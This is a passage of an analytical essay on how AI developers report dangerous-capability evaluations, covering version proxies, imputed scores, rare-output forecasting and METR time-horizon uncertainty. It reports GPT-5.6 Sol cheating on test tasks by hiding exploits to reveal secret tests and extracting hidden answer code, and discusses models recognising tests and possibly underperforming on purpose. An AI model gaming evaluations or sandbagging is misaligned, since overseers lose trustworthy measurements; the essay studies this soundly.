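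A commenter replied that Pro seemed to have the same weights as Thinking, plus software that collects several lines of reasoning and selects the best. On this view, the tests of Thinking should already show that it is safe to deploy even if a malicious user builds such software around it, so OpenAI's own version adds no new risk.

The critics largely accepted the description and added a prominent correction. They wrote that Pro was probably "just fancy scaffolding", that the gap in reporting went back at least to o3-pro, and that other people had complained about it before. They also wrote that they should have looked harder into what Pro was. In the comments, they agreed that "system" described their concern better than "model". But they still recommended that outsiders test such releases quickly, because the whole system can be more dangerous than the bare model. They pointed out that OpenAI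 charges far more for Pro and lists it separately for developers.

The commenter is right that Pro gives an attacker little they couldn't put together themselves by asking Thinking the same question eight times. But the tests of Thinking then have to allow for repeated attempts, and only two of the three cybersecurity tests in the GPT-5.4 card do. One uses pass@12, and the other passes the model on a scenario if any of 16 trials succeeds. The third counts single attempts because OpenAI wants it to measure consistency. OpenAI had in any case classified GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so a somewhat stronger Pro would also be High unless it reached the Critical level.

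The proxy is much weaker for AI research, where OpenAI concluded that Thinking was below the High threshold. One test behind that conclusion gives models a single attempt at each of 20 real problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The highest score by any model was 8.33%. If that reflects an 8.33% chance on every problem, eight attempts at each with perfect selection would solve 1 − 0.9167^8, or about 50%. If the successes all came from the same one or two problems, eight attempts would add nothing. The real figure is probably well below 50%, since it's hard to tell which diagnosis of a bug is correct. Still, the single-attempt score doesn't rule out a large jump, and OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound that different scaffolding could raise.

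Outsiders could test part of this cheaply. The same commenter suggested asking Thinking each question several times, having a model choose the best response, and comparing the score of the chosen responses with Thinking's usual score. This would only approximate Pro, because OpenAI doesn't give developers access to the full reasoning behind each response.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after GPT-5.4's, again discloses that one version's results stand in for another's. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and evaluates Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Readers of the card at least know that OpenAI considered whether Pro needed separate evaluation.

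### What a usable proxy needs

The developer should give the version details that STREAM asks for, with dates, separately for each test, because different tests often use different versions, as they did for o1. Outside evaluators' results need the same details. According to the GPT-5.4 card, two outside groups tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative" checkpoint, and readers have to trust that it was representative.

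The developer should then describe what changed and explain why the change is unlikely to affect the ability in question. A phrase like "minor improvements" is too vague. For example, a developer can reasonably reuse a virology score if the training altered only the model's tone, but reusing a hacking score is hard to justify if the training made the model better at using tools.

The best support for applying a snapshot's results to the released version is a rerun of part of the test on both. Suppose Model B's developer repeats 50 of the 200 virology questions, and the released version gets five right that the snapshot missed but misses four that the snapshot got right. That is a gain of two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 14. A snapshot scoring 30% is 19 points below the cutoff, so even a 14-point gain would leave the released version under it. If the snapshot scored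 44%, only four points below the cutoff, the developer should run the whole test again on the released version.

If the two versions differ in computing time, the report should state how many attempts the stronger setting makes and how it picks or combines them. It should also break the standard model's results down by task. Suppose Model B answers all 200 questions eight times, getting 30 right every time, 50 right some of the time and 120 wrong every time. A system that picks the best of those eight attempts could score at most 80 out of 200, or 40%. Even the top of the 95% interval, about 47%, is below the cutoff. The average score for the same answers might be about 27%, but this limit can't be worked out from the average alone. The limit doesn't apply to a system that makes many more attempts or combines partial answers, so the report has to specify which kind of system it covers.

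Finally, the developer should commit in advance to a point at which it will stop relying on the proxy. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured Pro where the standard model was near a threshold, but it didn't define "near". Model B's developer could promise to test the Pro version directly whenever the standard version scores within 15 points of the cutoff, and readers could then check whether it had kept the promise.

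## Calculating a missing score from other tests

If nobody has run the virology test on any version of Model B, the developer has no proxy result to use and can only estimate the score from Model B's other tests. The developer got "about 54" by the simplest method available, adding Model B's average gain on two other biology tests to Model A's virology score.

That method treats a point on one test as equal to a point on any other. Suppose the two biology tests were easy, and Model A scored 90% on them while Model B scored 97%. Model B would have made 70% fewer mistakes than Model A, a much bigger improvement than going from 47% to 54%. On the scale described below, an equal improvement in virology would put Model B at about 76%, far above the developer's cutoff of 55%.

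### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way to compare scores from tests of different difficulty. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They give each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a (the paper writes the slope as α). The expected score is then

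score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with ability around that point. The approach resembles item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who took different exams.

If a test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 2 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. If the model's ability could be 0.5 higher or lower, the score could be from 0.62 to 0.82. That range doesn't include any error in the difficulty, the slope or the formula. The same uncertainty in ability produces a wider range near the middle of the curve, where the curve is steepest. For Model B, which has an estimated score of 54%, the range is 42% to 66%.

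Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed one test, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the ability of the best available models rises by about 0.55 a year.

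The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, with a mean squared error of 0.0098, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about ten percentage points. The paper attributes these figures to "model fits and 10-fold cross validation", a procedure that hides a tenth of the scores at a time and predicts them from the rest, but it doesn't specify whether they describe the hidden scores or the fitted ones. They probably describe the hidden scores, because the same table's Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, implies a squared error of only about 0.005 on the fitted scores under the standard least-squares formula.

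An error of ten points is large for a safety decision. If the error behaves like a standard deviation, a 95% range around the example's 73% would be roughly 53% to 93%, even if the model's ability were known exactly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the same formula and combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the index now gives each model a 90% interval, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Methodology* also compares two tests of equal difficulty but different slopes. As a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the WeirdML test, but from 25% to 72% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. So Model B's developer needs the virology test's slope to put a range on an estimate, and can learn the slope only from other models that have taken the test.

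### How close the estimates come

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, use two underlying factors to describe models, one for general capability and one that separates subjects. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 tests, hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the predictions were further off than that. With an error of that size, a developer who estimates a score of 54% can't tell whether the true score is above or below 55%.

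They also tested a situation closer to a developer's. For each of 27 models, they predicted the model's scores using only older models' results and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 real ones.

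Some scores are much easier to predict than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that prediction errors were smaller when many models had taken the test, when its scores rose and fell with those on another test, and when the new model resembled one already in the data. They also built a tool to judge which predictions to trust, and the fifth it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. Predicted scores on a private virology test that only a handful of models have taken are unlikely to be in that group.

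When the researchers removed all the other tests in a test's category, the errors in estimating its score didn't clearly grow. Model B's developer therefore can't assume that its two biology tests are the best guide to virology just because they are about biology. The developer would have to check that scores on the biology and virology tests moved together in older models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos put estimates to a modest use, which is helping people decide whether a test is worth running. A prediction of 54% is close enough to the cutoff to be a good reason to run the virology test.

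### Why the result is missing

Whether a missing score can be estimated accurately depends partly on why it is missing. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three kinds of missing data, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies his distinction to AI tests.

Data are "missing completely at random" if the reason for the gap is unrelated to any score. Software faults can cause such gaps. The teams in the biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported operational problems. If crashes had been equally likely to destroy good and bad attempts, the surviving attempts would still be a fair sample, but not if long, ambitious attempts had crashed more often.

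The confusing term "missing at random" describes gaps that depend on information observers can see. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) leaves out high-school-level hacking challenges because they have become too easy to be informative. If OpenAI decided they were too easy based on earlier models' published scores, an outsider with the same scores can account for that and predict the missing result fairly well.

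Data are "missing not at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Meta did not disclose the results of its chemical and biological tests of Llama 4. If it withheld them because of what they showed, they are missing not at random, but outsiders don't know its reason. Refusals can also leave gaps on single questions, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* lists them as a cause of both completely random and non-random gaps. On a virology test, refusals are unlikely to be random, because a model trained to avoid helping with weapons will mostly refuse the questions most closely related to weapons.

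Imputation is biased when results are missing because of their values. Suppose ten developers have models that score alike on every other test, and the models' true virology scores are 42, 45, 48, 50, 53, 56, 58, 60, 63 and 65. Each developer publishes its score only if it is below 55. An outsider sees five scores, which average just under 48, and estimates 48 for each of the other five, which in fact average about 60.

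The usual check, in which the outsider hides each published score in turn and predicts it from the other four, won't reveal the mistake. Those predictions miss by about four points on average, while the predictions for the five missing scores miss by almost 13. A more sophisticated method wouldn't help either, because the published scores would be exactly the same if the other five developers had simply run out of time and their models would also have averaged 48.

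Research on imputation has the same limitation. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) points out that naturally missing scores have no true values to test predictions against. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) combines two methods to predict missing scores and sets the weight on each by checking predictions against observed scores. In *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), the researchers lacked 47,521 results, 4.29% of their data, and filled in most of them with a model trained only on the results they had. They attribute the gaps to unavailable model checkpoints, among other causes. The approach is probably harmless when results are missing for that reason, but it would be risky for results that developers had chosen to withhold.

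Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting. They estimated models' abilities once from tests on which at least one leading AI company had published a score, and again from tests on which none had. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first set, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the tests often produced gaps that large, so the researchers didn't count this as evidence of selective reporting. They could make the comparison only because outsiders run many general tests, so the same check wouldn't be possible for a virology test that only the developer can run.

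### Where dangerous capabilities break the pattern

The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a model the same ability in every subject, which its authors acknowledge is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model can get a low index even if it is very capable in its field. If Model B's developer had trained it heavily on virology papers, an imputed score would be too low.

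Estimating several abilities for each model, rather than one, helps to some extent. CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, is one of the five tests at one extreme of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor, so a single number for general ability would miss part of what it measures. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human*, a post on LessWrong, extends Epoch's approach to four abilities. But this method can estimate a model's virology skill only if the model has taken some test that depends on that skill.

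A developer can also reduce a dangerous skill without much effect on general scores, by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data or removing the knowledge after training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a removal method that lowered scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while largely preserving general ability. If Model B's developer had used this method, the imputed virology score would be too high. If instead the developers of most other models had removed the knowledge and Model B's had not, the virology test would look harder than it is and Model B's imputed score would be too low, which is the more dangerous error.

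Refusals distort the estimate in the same way. Suppose a model could answer 70% of the virology questions correctly but scores 49% because it refuses many of them. If every model in the data behaved like this, the fit would overestimate the test's difficulty by about 0.9 units, assuming a slope of 1. An imputed score would then roughly predict Model B's score with similar refusals, not what it could do without them.

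Scores near a test's maximum provide little information about ability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to 1.1 units, or about two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, while a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.08 units. If Model B has near-perfect scores on most general tests, its ability could be almost anything above a certain level. Epoch AI therefore includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Even a few errors in a test's answer key make the estimate worse, because the formula assumes that a strong enough model can approach 100%, which no model can do on a flawed test.

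Imputed scores are unreliable for new, hard tests on which earlier models scored near zero. Suppose two older models with abilities of 1.0 and 1.5 scored 2% and 4% on a 100-question test. A curve through those two points predicts 17% for a new model with an ability of 2.6. Two more lucky answers from the second model would raise that prediction to 44%. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models have done well. That would make the next model's imputed score too low.

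Hacking tests are especially prone to this. Most models score near the bottom on Cybench, one of the 38 tests in the paper. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models begin to solve complex hacking challenges only after their general ability passes a threshold. Results from below that threshold are little help in predicting how steeply scores will rise above it.

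Evidence on whether general scores predict safety-related ones is mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with their results on R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Overall accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores across 20 models. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores, down from 0.85 across the first nine models tested.

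R-Judge measures judgment rather than dangerous ability, so its results don't transfer directly to virology. But the drop from 0.85 to 0.16 suggests that a formula fitted to a private test taken by nine models might match all nine scores and still fail to predict a tenth.

It is unclear whether any AI developer has published an imputed score for a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic has adopted the underlying method, but to measure general capability. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic adapted Epoch's index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private tests. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's because its private and public data overlap so little. OpenAI had no usable hacking result for a gpt-oss variant called cybermax, because the challenges had been in its training data, so it left the variant out of the chart.

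### Forecasting rare outputs from small samples

A developer's test may be too small to produce the figure readers need. If Model B gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 requests, the developer still doesn't know how many it would give to 100,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the test requests that came closest to causing harm to estimate the risk from a larger number of requests. A model's answers vary, so each request has some probability of producing the harmful answer, even if that answer never appeared in the test. For most of their experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model. They then took the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests.

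The method assumes that −ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with ln n, where p is the highest probability expected among n requests. This means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is 1.5.

| Requests | −ln p | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% (measured) |
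| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% (forecast) |

A test with one answer per request would probably find nothing at the first two sizes. By 100,000 requests, somebody will probably have found a request that works about one time in eight.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample. The lower rate is an advantage because underestimates falsely reassure developers.

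Some of the forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Errors that large don't always matter in practice, because many of the probabilities were tiny. But a model report that printed such a forecast without a range would make the method look far more precise than it is.

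In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers drew repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. Their forecasts were right three times out of four about when the riskiest request would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. A keyword is only a rough sign that an answer contains useful instructions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses the riskiest requests to forecast harm from unseen ones, and reports reliable results. Its researchers used 30% of 7,725 requests (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each) to forecast the other 70%, which is little more than a twofold extrapolation. The task was even easier if paraphrases of the same request were in both groups.

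Jones and colleagues assume that the requests a model receives after release resemble those in the test. A developer can make that resemblance more likely by sampling from past use or running a small trial release. The assumption doesn't hold for an attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal, and the experiments on dangerous substances deliberately covered only people who don't adapt their requests.

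## Reporting a range or a bound when the measurement is unreliable

An evaluator can run the whole test on the right version of a model and still not get a figure it trusts. METR had this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release. METR (2026) put the model's "50% time horizon" at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. It published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust.

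METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for 12 hours.

### From passes and failures to hours

In a March 2026 post about its statistical methods, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task, usually six to eight times, marks every run as a pass or a failure, and fits a curve:

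chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Ho and colleagues fitted the same S-shaped curve to benchmark scores, using difficulty instead of the logarithm of task length.

A model with a horizon h of 12 hours and a slope β of 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, should succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Because this curve is so flat, small changes in scoring can change the horizon a lot. If the success rate on tasks of one length rises from 40% to 50% and the slope stays the same, the horizon almost doubles.

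### Scoring the runs in which the model cheated

METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

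| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose the model attempts a task six times. It succeeds once and fails twice without cheating, and it cheats in the other three runs. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR discards the runs with cheating, and 67% if cheating counts as success.

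Each method assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model would never have solved the task honestly, although a model may take a shortcut on a problem it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes it would always have solved the task honestly. Discarding them assumes they would have succeeded as often as the other runs, which is unlikely if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck.

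Discarding also left METR with no data on several long tasks. Those tasks did the most to limit how high the estimate could go, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates are extrapolations too. In March, METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the 270-hour estimate comes from extending the curve to nine times that length.

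The table's lowest and highest figures aren't strict limits either. METR had earlier recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve drop more steeply. So if some of Sol's cheating was on short tasks, counting it as success might lower Sol's estimate.

If METR had followed its standard method, it would have published only the 11.3-hour figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. Readers would have concluded that Sol was unremarkable, even though that impression depended on a scoring rule. Omitting the result would also have hidden the problem. METR instead published all three figures, which let readers see how much the result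 depended on its treatment of cheating.

METR's overall conclusion was that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It cited other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and didn't rely on any of the three figures. It also seems to have kept the figures off its time-horizon chart. METR's policy is to add a model's horizon once it has an estimate it considers reliable, and in early September the chart's update log still had no entry for Sol.

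A developer can treat refusals in the same way. Model B's 49% on the virology test counts its 60 refusals as wrong answers, and counting them all as right would give 79%. Unlike METR's horizons, these are true limits for this set of questions, as long as Model B's other answers stay the same. Model B would need to get only 12 of the 60 refused questions right to reach the developer's 55% cutoff. It got 70% of the others right, so it is probably above the cutoff.

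### "At least 16 hours"

Sometimes the test is too easy to show how capable a model is. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and METR had too few that were hard enough. METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

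In METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours", 16 hours is the point beyond which the suite stops giving reliable measurements. It is easy to mistake for a minimum, but the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. The true horizon is unlikely to be below 8.5 hours if the rest of the method is sound. A developer that reports a bound should state whether it comes from the limits of the test or from a statistical calculation.

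METR avoided this ambiguity in its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by putting the horizon "between 75m and 350m" and giving its best estimate, 2 hours 42 minutes, in brackets.

Adding harder tasks can narrow a range like this. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. According to METR (2026), the upper limit of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest.

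METR updated the suite again in November. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the suite's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal, citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week. He gives no interval for this second-hand figure.

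### A correction smaller than the margin of error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated its figures for the strongest models. Its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

That is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The post explaining the correction examines other possible sources of error, several of which are larger than the mistake.

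| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Errors in the recorded human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |

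METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the runs, so they cover chance variation in which tasks were chosen and how individual runs turned out. They don't cover uncertainty about the shape of the curve or errors in the human times. Estimates from the alternatives METR tried mostly fell within the published intervals, but only because those intervals were already very wide. A narrow interval that left out the same errors would have given readers false confidence.

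Even the direction of the error is disputed. METR suspects that its longest recorded task times are exaggerated, because the most extreme values in noisy data usually are, and this would make its horizons too high. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) argues for a correction in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, but those who gave up might have needed much longer. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

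ErnestScribbler also found that treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The rate of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its new model is better than its old one and still be unsure how capable either is.

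### What ten runs can tell you

Many dangerous-capability tests are too expensive to run more than a few times. Suppose Model B fails all ten attempts at a simulated network attack. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 26%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the success rate. A model that succeeds one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of failing all ten runs.

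A developer would need 59 consecutive failures to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. The 16 failures that OpenAI first recorded for ChatGPT agent on one network scenario were compatible with a success rate of up to 17%.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65% for the true success rate. Three or more successes in ten would be very unlikely if the true rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%.

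This interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends, while the 26% bound for no successes puts all of it at one end. Splitting the error would raise the upper limit for no successes to 31%. Either method is acceptable, but the developer has to specify in the report which one it used, or readers might mistake the gap between 26% and 31% for a real difference.

The range from 7% to 65% is wide, but both ends matter to a defender. At a 7% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and at 65%, two attempts give an 88% chance. A single success also proves that the model can complete the attack under the test conditions, whatever its long-run success rate.

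Comparing two models is harder. Suppose Model A fails all ten runs and Model B succeeds in three of ten. If both models had the same true success rate, all three successes would come from Model B about one time in ten, so a standard two-sided test would find no significant difference. A developer could then truthfully report that Model B "did not significantly outperform" Model A, but this would give readers the wrong impression.

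### When "no significant difference" isn't reassuring

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) faced this problem when testing people rather than models. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI help or only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

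This result does not show that AI gave no help. By a standard approximation, the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the novices' completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference.

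Very few people finished the whole series, so the researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks. By that measure, AI help multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The central estimate now favours AI, but the interval still includes no effect.

The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the mid-2025 models it used, because the interval excludes a tripling of success on a typical task. The interval doesn't exclude a doubling. A report that states only "no significant difference" leaves out both facts. For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval is probably the most important number in the study, because it is the largest effect reasonably consistent with the results.

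### Errors that more data won't fix

Running a test more often narrows the interval, but it doesn't correct a mistake that affects every run. Suppose poor prompting lowers Model B's success rate on the network attack from 60% to 30%. With three successes in ten runs, the interval is 7% to 65%, which still includes the true 60% rate. With 300 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 27% to 33%, which looks much better but excludes the true rate.

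METR tries to avoid this by adjusting its agent software on separate practice tasks before the real test, and then checking whether the model had enough computing budget. Readers can't tell from the interval whether such checks took place or how well they worked.

The tasks might also be a poor sample of the work that matters. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they are easy to score automatically but unlike most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the tasks as contrived and argues that the group of people who supplied the comparison times was small and biased.

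OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a rough comparison with real work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's drawn through those two figures crosses 50% success at a little over two hours, a small fraction of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The two measures differ in their tasks, in how they estimate human time and possibly in the models used, so the gap doesn't directly measure METR's error. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

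METR's November update tried to cover some of what the earlier suite missed. Newsroom America reports that in one exercise, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even a precise time horizon from the old tasks would not have revealed that weakness.

A model might also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model deliberately did worse in every test run, the results would be consistent, and the interval would be narrow but too low.

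METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment as well. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating could also affect the 11.3-hour estimate. METR could mark a cheating run as a failure only if it caught the cheating. Any cheating it missed counted as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high if it missed enough.

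There is no formula for how much these problems should widen the interval. A developer should describe them next to it, preferably with a result that indicates roughly how large they are, such as the model's scores with two different sets of prompts.

### Will readers quote only one end?

A common objection to printing a range is that readers will repeat whichever end suits them. OpenAI's critics could quote 270 hours for Sol as proof of a sudden jump, and its defenders could quote 11.3 hours as proof that nothing had changed. On this view, METR should have published nothing until it had a figure it trusted.

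The coverage of Sol is some evidence against this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave both 11.3 and 270 hours and repeated METR's warning that the figures were barely usable. Transformer explained all three ways of scoring the cheating. Neither outlet favoured one result over the others, though two specialist outlets are a small sample.

Readers seem more likely to drop a range when it comes with a central figure. METR's chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 as a dot at 12 hours, and Lee found the interval of 5 to 66 hours only by hovering over the dot. David Rein, a METR researcher, felt he had to insist, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post written to calm reactions to the result for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the figure as "up to sixteen hours now" and leaves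 out both METR's "at least" and its interval.

The same thing happened with METR's November study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* first reported that the pace had doubled, then gave the estimate of 1.9 times and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, also began with "twice as fast" and later gave METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times. Newsroom America reported only the doubling.

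Ranges often get dropped, as the objection says, but the number people keep is usually the middle one. If the middle number is no more likely to be true than the rest of the range, the developer should leave it out. Model B's cell could read "49% to 79%, depending on 60 questions the model refused to answer". Anyone who copies the cell would have to delete part of it to get a single score.

Omitting the figure deprives readers of useful evidence even when the range is wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally and that its interval is very wide. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Cotra works at METR and knows the method's weaknesses, yet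 the result changed her mind. If METR had withheld it, outsiders would have had to rely on older models' results and the trend, both of which suggested slower progress.

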